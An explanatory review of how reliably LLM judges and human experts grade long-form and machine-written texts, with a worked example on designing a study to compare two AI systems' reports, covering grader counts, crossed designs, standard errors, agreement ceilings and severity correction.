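Smaller models sometimes did better taking items one at a time. On the biology answers, this cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 26% to 16%. Dev and colleagues think the more complicated methods may have overfitted to the artificial examples used to tune them. They did not test reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, so the ranking of methods might not hold for those.

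RAND's result is compatible with the advice to use one call per criterion, because Dev and colleagues measured the error in the overall score, while Sunkavalli measured whether separate scores carried separate information. If only the total matters, extra calls may not be worth paying for. A teacher who wants to tell a student that the evidence is weak but the organisation is good needs scores that distinguish the two.

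### Grading how serious an omission is

Models may need a rubric most when the scale has no obvious meaning. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) wanted to grade how much it matters when notes of medical consultations, like those that AI scribes write, leave out a fact. Two models grading this without a rubric had a kappa of 0.177, while two models with a written rubric reached 0.662.

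The rubric probably doesn't explain all of the improvement. The models without a rubric were successive versions from one family grading 171 facts, while the graders with a rubric came from different families and graded 683. No pair graded the same facts both with and without the rubric. An independent clinician later applied the rubric to 12 findings without seeing the existing grades, and matched 9 of them exactly and the other 3 within one grade. This is better evidence that different graders can apply the rubric consistently, though the sample is small.

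The study also found that judges often miss omissions, a weakness that matters for any long text. Fox and colleagues made pairs of notes that differed by one error. Judges scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was something added or altered, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission, where guessing would give 50%. Rewording the question or taking votes made no useful difference. It helped to have the model list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one. One prompt that did this flagged 37% of the notes with omissions and 6% of the complete ones. The advantage of simple prompts in RAND's study therefore doesn't hold for finding omissions.

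### Longer texts and machine-written texts

All the essays in the twelve-judge audit were short and written by people. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared LLM judges with experts on longer texts, including research reports, surveys of scientific literature and creative writing. These averaged 9,250 tokens, or very roughly 7,000 English words. The best of 32 combinations of model and prompt matched the experts' judgements 67% of the time, and the average was 56%. The paper gives no comparable rate for one expert against another, so 67% could be close to the best achievable rate or well below it.

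Accuracy fell with length on some datasets and rose on others, so length alone didn't explain the difficulty. Rubrics raised average accuracy from 55% to 71% on one set of research reports but lowered it on medical reviews. In one case, a user asked how to simulate an electric field when a molecule's orientation is uncertain. The answer ran to about 12,000 tokens but addressed that problem in a few sentences. Qwen3-Max scored the answer 9.26, while the human score was 5.87.

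Two studies of machine-written research found that LLM judges do about as well as individual experts. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) had 50 people with graduate training compare ten pairs of machine-written research reports. Any two of them agreed 58% of the time, and an LLM judge matched an individual 68% of the time. As with TASTE's researchers, agreement was so low that even a perfect judge could match an individual only about 70% of the time. The LLM judge was close to that limit, although with only ten pairs the margin of error runs from 54% to 80%. In *InsightPro* (2026), GPT-6 Astra's scores for 72 machine-written research ideas correlated with experts' scores at 0.59, and the experts' scores correlated with each other at 0.57. Those ideas came from six systems, so they probably varied more in quality than TASTE's proposals.

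Other studies show that judges agree less with people on machine-written text than on human-written text. In *BenGER* (2026), which covers answers to German legal problems, judge and human scores for the correctness of the result correlated at 0.76 on answers by people and 0.62 on answers by models. In *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026), which covers humanitarian situation reports, one judge's kappa with a human was 0.76 on professionals' reports and 0.47 on machine-written ones. Some of these drops may occur because the machine-written texts are more alike, which lowers both statistics. Either way, a judge's performance on human essays is a poor guide to its performance on machine-written reports.

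Asking people whether an LLM judge's scores look reasonable is not a good substitute for independent grading. In *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026), five annotators read a judge's scores and reasons for 254 criteria applied to long reports, and called them reasonable 97.5% of the time. Like the supervisors who re-marked A-level scripts, they had seen the scores first. Their 32 objections were spread over 29 criteria, so they almost never objected to the same score. Agreement between the annotators was still high (an AC1 of 0.95) because they approved nearly every score.

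Machine-written text also tends to get top scores on rubrics designed for students. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), GPT-4.1 wrote 20 essays for Estonia's school-leaving exam, and an automated grader gave 19 of them the maximum of 27 points. The same grader gave students' essays an average of 18.

*When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026) examines which criteria produce such gaps when people do the grading. Three Korean language students scored 24 machine-written essays and six by school pupils on a 100-point rubric. The machine-written essays averaged 72 points and the pupils' 53. Nearly half of the gap came from spelling and appropriate register, where the machine-written essays got full marks almost every time. Pupils scored highest, or tied for highest, on creativity and natural phrasing,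 but the readers barely agreed on those criteria (single-reader ICCs of 0.09 to 0.19).

The study is small, and the readers were also guessing who wrote each essay. But if every machine-written text gets full marks for the qualities that graders can judge consistently, the texts will differ mostly in qualities on which graders disagree.

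## Planning a grading study of machine-written reports: a worked example

Anyone who compares AI systems by their writing has to plan for disagreement among graders. Suppose an agency wants to know which of two systems, X and Y, writes better reports. Experts will score each report from 1 to 10. Reading a report properly takes about an hour, and the agency can pay for 300 gradings. It has to decide how many reports to commission, how many people should grade each one, and whether a language model could do some of the grading.

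### How many graders a single report needs

If one grader's scores have a reliability of 0.36, about the level of agreement among HealthBench's physicians, then by the Spearman-Brown formula the average of k graders has a reliability of k × 0.36 / (1 + (k − 1) × 0.36). That is 0.53 for two graders, 0.69 for four, 0.82 for eight and 0.90 for 16. If the agency had to decide which individual reports to publish, it would need several graders for each, and at eight per report, 300 gradings would cover only 37 reports.

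Suppose, though, that a quarter of what the graders have in common is a liking for polished layout, and the rest is a sense of quality. The average of eight graders still has a reliability of 0.82, because the formula counts everything graders share as signal. But its correlation with quality is only 0.78, and adding more graders could not raise it above 0.87. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, makes the same point about LLM judges that favour longer answers or whichever answer comes first. Such a judge can be perfectly consistent, so agreement statistics don't expose the bias. Changing the irrelevant feature does expose it, as when a judge picks a different answer after the order is swapped.

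Averaging is also misleading when graders want different things. If half the experts value original analysis and prefer X by a point, and the other half value a quick, usable summary and prefer Y by a point, the average difference is zero. Adding more graders would make that estimate more precise, but it still wouldn't reflect any grader's opinion. The agency would learn more by looking at each group's scores separately, provided it knows which kind of reader its reports are for.

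### More prompts or more graders

To compare systems, the agency needs only accurate average scores. Three sources of variation besides the systems' overall quality affect that accuracy. Their sizes below are assumptions, in points on the 10-point scale.

| Source of variation | Example | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt by system | X is unusually good on energy policy | 1.0 |
| Grader by text | One expert dislikes one report, or misreads it | 1.2 |
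| Severity | One expert scores everything low | 0.8 |

These figures fit a reliability of 0.36. If the prompts also differ a little in difficulty (a standard deviation of 0.4), real differences between reports have a variance of 1.16 and one grader's errors have a variance of 2.08. Reliability is then 1.16 / (1.16 + 2.08), or about 0.36.

The large prompt-by-system figure has a precedent in tests of people, where performance depends heavily on which tasks someone happens to get, so a dependable score needs many tasks. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the most important finding in performance assessment.

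Have each grader who reads X's report on a prompt also read Y's, so that severity drops out of the difference. This is a crossed design. Stanford AIMS Lab's chapter gives the error for one system's average, and the error variance of a difference between two systems is twice as large:

error² = 2 × (prompt-by-system variance / prompts + grader-by-text variance / gradings per system)

With 50 prompts and three graders per report, each system gets 150 gradings, and the standard error is √(2 × (1/50 + 1.44/150)), or 0.24. With 150 prompts and one grader per report, the number of gradings is the same, so the grader-by-text term doesn't change, but the prompt term falls to a third of its size and the standard error falls to 0.18. A study has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 2.8 standard errors, so the agency could detect a gap of 0.7 points with 50 prompts and 0.5 points with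 150.

In a nested design, each system has its own graders, and severity no longer cancels.

| Design, always 300 gradings | Standard error of the difference |
| --- | --- |
| 50 prompts, three graders per report, same graders for both systems | 0.24 |
| 150 prompts, one grader per report, same grader for both systems | 0.18 |
| 150 prompts, ten graders for X and ten others for Y | 0.40 |
| 150 prompts, one grader for X and another for Y | 1.15 |

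In the last row, severity alone contributes √2 × 0.8, or 1.13, and would contribute the same amount even with 10,000 prompts. An organisation can easily end up with this design by accident, for example by sending X's reports to one contractor and Y's to another.

A crossed design doesn't protect against graders who prefer one system's style. Stanford AIMS Lab's chapter calls this grader-by-system variance, and its contribution to the error shrinks only with the number of different graders. Suppose the corresponding standard deviation is 0.4. If one person graded all 150 prompts, the standard error would be 0.59 instead of 0.18. With 15 graders taking ten prompts each, it would be 0.23. The agency can account for this without knowing the 0.4 in advance by working out each grader's average difference between X and Y, then calculating the standard error from those 15 averages, which already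 include the graders' preferences.

Other researchers are much less comfortable with one grader per text. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2026) found that even 5 to 10 ratings per item are too few for reliable significance tests with many common metrics. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that results look less significant when the analysis allows for differences between raters, and that collecting more ratings per item is an efficient remedy.

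The best design depends on how many prompts are available and what they cost. If the agency had only 50 prompts, it could spend extra money only on more graders. Ten graders per report would take 1,000 gradings and reduce the error to 0.21, which is still larger than the error from 300 gradings spread over 150 prompts. New prompts may also be expensive, since a realistic one can need reference files and an expert to write it. With the variances assumed here, one grader per report is best if a new prompt costs less than about three gradings, two if it costs about three to eight, and three if it costs about eight to 17.

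With one grader per report, the agency also can't calculate agreement. A mixed design solves this with a small loss of precision. If three experts grade each report on 20 prompts and one expert grades each report on another 90, the total is still 300 gradings. The standard error rises by 0.02 to 0.20, and the agency can use 40 reports to measure how much its experts disagree.

A pilot would replace the assumed variances with estimates. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) used a pilot for model calls on a multiple-choice benchmark. Its pilot of 30 questions suggested that differences between questions caused about 80% of the variance, so the plan was to use the remaining 170 questions before trying different wordings of the prompt.

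The agency could also ask graders which report they prefer. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) gives the number of comparisons needed as roughly 2.63 divided by the square of the margin, which is the distance of the win rate from 50%. This number gives a 90% chance of detecting a real preference at the usual 5% significance level. A half-point lead in the example would give X a win rate of about 59%, which would take some 330 comparisons to detect. Numerical scores would need only about 205 prompts, because a preference doesn't record how much better one report is. That advantage would shrink if experts judge two reports more consistently side by side than by scoring each. The paper's own example uses a pilot of 50 comparisons with a 56% win rate to calculate that 731 are needed. But with 50 comparisons the standard error of the win rate is 7 points, larger than the 6-point margin,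 so a plan based on such a pilot could be badly wrong.

### The ceiling on an automated grader

Since expert hours are the bottleneck, the agency will want to know whether an LLM judge could take over. The obvious check is to compare its scores with people's, but noisy human scores limit how good any judge can look. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, derived the limit. Treat each human score as a true score plus an independent error, where the true score is the average that an endless supply of graders would give. For a perfect judge, which always gives the true score,

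correlation with the human scores = SD of true scores / SD of human scores = √reliability

If one human's scores have a reliability of 0.36, a perfect judge's scores can correlate with them at no more than 0.60. A team that expected a correlation of 0.8 would reject the judge.

| Graders averaged | Reliability of their average | Correlation of the average with one further grader | Perfect judge's correlation with the average |
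| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 8 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.90 |

The third column is Uto's "human-like" target, the agreement a judge would reach if it had as much error as one human rater. Researchers often treat the agreement between two humans as the ceiling, but Uto shows that this is too low. In simulations on a 0-to-10 scale with a rater error of 2 points, two raters had a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.68 with each other, while a perfect judge had 0.89 with their average. On ELLIPSE, a set of essays by English learners, the human raters averaged 0.50 with each other. A model trained to score such essays reached 0.69, though on a different split of the data. This is above the human-like target of 0.58 but well below the ceiling of 0.82, so the model may already do better than a single rater and still have a lot of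 room to improve.

Uto notes that shared rater bias makes the true ceiling lower than the formula suggests. It can also make the wrong judge look best. In the earlier example, a liking for polish accounts for one-quarter of the variance the graders share. A judge that measured only quality would correlate at 0.52 with one grader's scores. A judge that also rewarded polish exactly as much as the graders do would reach 0.60, and the agency would choose it.

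*Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) shows how errors in yes/no labels can hide a classifier's mistakes. If the human labels are right 90% of the time, a perfect classifier matches 90% of them. A classifier that is right only 80% of the time can also match 90% if it repeats every human mistake and adds some of its own. When a report's claims can be checked against a source, checking them is better than measuring how well a judge predicts what people thought of them.

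### Tests for replacing human graders

A correlation doesn't show whether the agency should replace human graders with the judge. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) describes a test that gives a yes or no. It needs at least three human graders and 50 to 100 texts. Suppose A, B and C each grade 100 reports. The test sets A aside and counts the reports where the judge's score is at least as close to B's and C's scores as A's score is. It also counts the reports where A's score is at least as close to them as the judge's is. It repeats this for B and then for C. The judge beats a grader if its count is significantly higher than the grader's count minus an allowance for how much cheaper the judge is. It passes if it beats at least half of the graders, which here means two of the three.

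Even with this allowance, the test is strict when there are few texts. Suppose the judge does at least as well as A on 60 reports, and A does at least as well as the judge on 64, with ties counting for both. With an allowance of 10 points, the judge is within the limit, but not by a statistically significant margin, so it doesn't win. On 100 reports, it would need to lead A by about five. Calderon and colleagues ran the test on ten datasets with six models, and on nine of the datasets at least one model passed with some version of the prompt.

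That test requires the same people to grade everything. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement, which 11 of its 20 datasets didn't meet. The method draws a random sample of texts, with several human scores for each, and measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha. It then swaps one human score per text for the model's, measures agreement again, and repeats the process with new samples. The model passes if the swap almost never lowers agreement by more than a set margin. The default margin allows disagreement (1 − alpha) to grow by a tenth. If alpha is 0.36, disagreement is 0.64, so alpha may fall by about 0.06.

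Across 18 models and 20 datasets, the models passed in 35% of cases with a standard prompt and in 47% with the best of five prompting techniques for each model. The 47% reflects several attempts per model, so the 35% is a better guide to how an untuned judge would do. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2, because below that there is hardly any shared opinion for a model to preserve. The agency's experts meet that threshold, but TASTE's researchers, whose kappa was about 0.06 before discussion, would not have.

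Both tests need at least three human scores per text, and about 100 texts often suffice for Omar and colleagues' version. That is 300 gradings, the agency's whole budget. They may still be worthwhile, because a judge that passes can be reused in later studies, but the same gradings would be poorly suited to comparing X with Y.

Resnick and colleagues measure a model by its "rater equivalence", the smallest number of people whose combined judgement does as well as the model. They score the model and panels of each size against the same human graders. In the example, a judge whose scores correlate at 0.47 with a single grader's does about as well as three graders, whose average would reach 0.475 (third column of the table above). Combining the panel's scores badly makes the model look better than it is. When disagreement reflects real differences in judgement, Resnick and colleagues advise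 scoring the model against one person at a time and averaging the results, because a majority vote discards the minority's opinion.

None of these figures would reveal that a judge favours X. If a judge scores X's reports 0.2 points too high and Y's 0.2 too low, agreement hardly changes because the shift is small next to a typical grader's error of more than a point. But the shift changes the measured difference between the systems by 0.4 points, more than twice the standard error of the 150-prompt study.

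A statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, looks for this directly. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, estimate the quality of the systems and the faults of the graders in one model:

score on a hidden scale = baseline + grader effect + system effect + grader-by-system effect + length effect

Estimated cut-off points convert the hidden scale into scores from 1 to 10. The grader effect measures how harshly each judge scores. The grader-by-system effect shows whether a judge favors one system, such as one built on the same model as the judge, and the length effect shows whether a judge gives longer answers higher scores. Each estimate comes with a range of plausible values, and researchers can decide beforehand how small an effect must be for them to ignore it. Dubois and colleagues demonstrate this method on simulated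 data, so their results are not evidence of how biased real judges are.

It is hard to get enough data to estimate the grader-by-system effect. If the judge's scores for individual texts are as erratic as a person's, and one expert scores both reports on 50 prompts, the estimate of the judge's bias toward one system has a standard error of 0.34. A bias of 0.4 would probably go unnoticed. With 150 prompts the standard error falls to 0.20, but the human grading again takes the agency's whole budget.

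The agency could still benefit from the judge by having it score thousands of reports and correcting its scores with human scores on a random subset. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) offers a sample-size formula for such designs. The fraction of human gradings saved is at most the square of the correlation between the judge's and the human's scores, in this case their scores for the difference between X and Y on a prompt. A correlation of 0.5 would save a quarter, or 38 of the 150 prompts. Even a perfect judge would save only about 40%, because the agency would have to establish that it was perfect from noisy human scores. The paper's framework assumes one human reviewer per item and doesn't account for unreliable reviewers.

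*Long-Form Tasks* (Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink, 2024), a method from the same institute, combines machine grading with a small human check. The tasks ask a model for detailed laboratory instructions, such as how to make a petunia resistant to a pesticide without spreading the modification through pollen. An LLM judge scores each answer from 0 to 10 on a cumulative rubric. It works upwards and stops at the first level whose requirements the answer doesn't meet. A plan that scores 5 or more counts as feasible. The judge grades each answer ten times, and the median is the final score. For each task, two experts then regrade five answers chosen at random from those the judge rated feasible.

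On the petunia task, the experts lowered the scores of more than 70% of the answers they checked. The rubric required the plan to name the specific vector, the DNA that carries the new gene into the cell. Many answers named only a generic one, which the judge accepted and the experts didn't. The ten repetitions couldn't remove this leniency. But the experts checked only high-scoring answers, so they could find leniency but not harshness, and regression to the mean would have lowered some scores anyway. Checking the same number of answers from the whole range would take no more work.

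The cumulative rubric can turn a disagreement over one requirement into a large gap in scores. If two graders differ over a requirement at level 3, one may stop at 2 while the other continues to 8. Pencharz and colleagues partly address this with a second score that gives credit for every requirement met, whatever its level.

### Correcting human scores for severity

If different graders scored different systems in a finished study, the many-facet Rasch model can correct some of the resulting bias, provided enough graders have texts in common. TestDaF uses this model to adjust for severity. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, applied it to 6,312 ratings that OpenAI had collected to compare 19 sources of news summaries, mostly language models. Fifteen trained raters had scored the summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy,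 coherence and overall quality.

Some raters were consistently lenient and others severe, and one stayed so close to the middle of the scale that the researchers flagged that rater for review. T5 had the highest raw average of the language models. After the correction, two models that OpenAI had trained on human preferences scored higher than both T5 and the summaries written by people. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that raw averages might lead developers to choose the wrong system.

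That is possible, but this dataset isn't a convincing example. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on (a crossed design), so a severe rater lowered every system's average by about the same amount. Severity should have changed the ranking very little. The researchers couldn't estimate a model that included all the systems at once, so they fitted a separate one to each system. Each model has its own zero point, so some of the reordering may come from comparing scores on different scales. They call the work a proof of concept. They advise collecting three to five ratings per text where possible and ensuring that no group of raters works on texts that nobody else sees, which is sound advice whatever the ranking.

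### What the study should report

The agency should report the number of prompts, the number of graders, and whether the same person scored both systems on a prompt. Depending on these details, 300 gradings can give a standard error of 0.18 or 1.15, and a reader can't tell which from the averages. The agency should also report the order in which graders read the reports and whether they knew which system had written each one.

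The margin of error should account for variation among graders as well as prompts. For the 15-grader design with some favouritism, a half-point lead for X has a 95% interval of about 0.05 to 0.95. Ignoring variation among graders would narrow the interval to between 0.15 and 0.85 and make the lead look more certain than it is. If the interval includes zero, the agency should report the smallest difference the study could have detected. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* recommends calling such a comparison underpowered, because failing to find a difference with too few judgements is not evidence that the systems are equal.

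The agency should report an agreement coefficient alongside the result, with its exact form and the spread of scores, but the coefficient can't replace the interval. Readers also need the average difference for each criterion and each grader. If 14 graders preferred X slightly and one preferred Y strongly, the agency should look at that one grader's reasons. If seven preferred X and eight preferred Y, its experts are divided, and reporting only an overall winner would hide that.

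If an LLM judge did any of the scoring, the study should give the exact model version and the prompt, since a new version can shift every score. It should also report how harshly the judge scores compared with people, and estimate how much it favours each system, with a margin of error. The judge's correlation with human scores should appear alongside the highest correlation those scores allow, because a correlation of 0.5 is disappointing if the maximum is 0.9 but very good if it is 0.6.

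Finally, the agency should publish every individual score with an anonymous code for the grader who gave it. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* notes that public benchmarks often leave these codes out. Without them, other researchers can't correct for severity, check whether one grader's taste decided the result, or estimate how many graders the next study will need.
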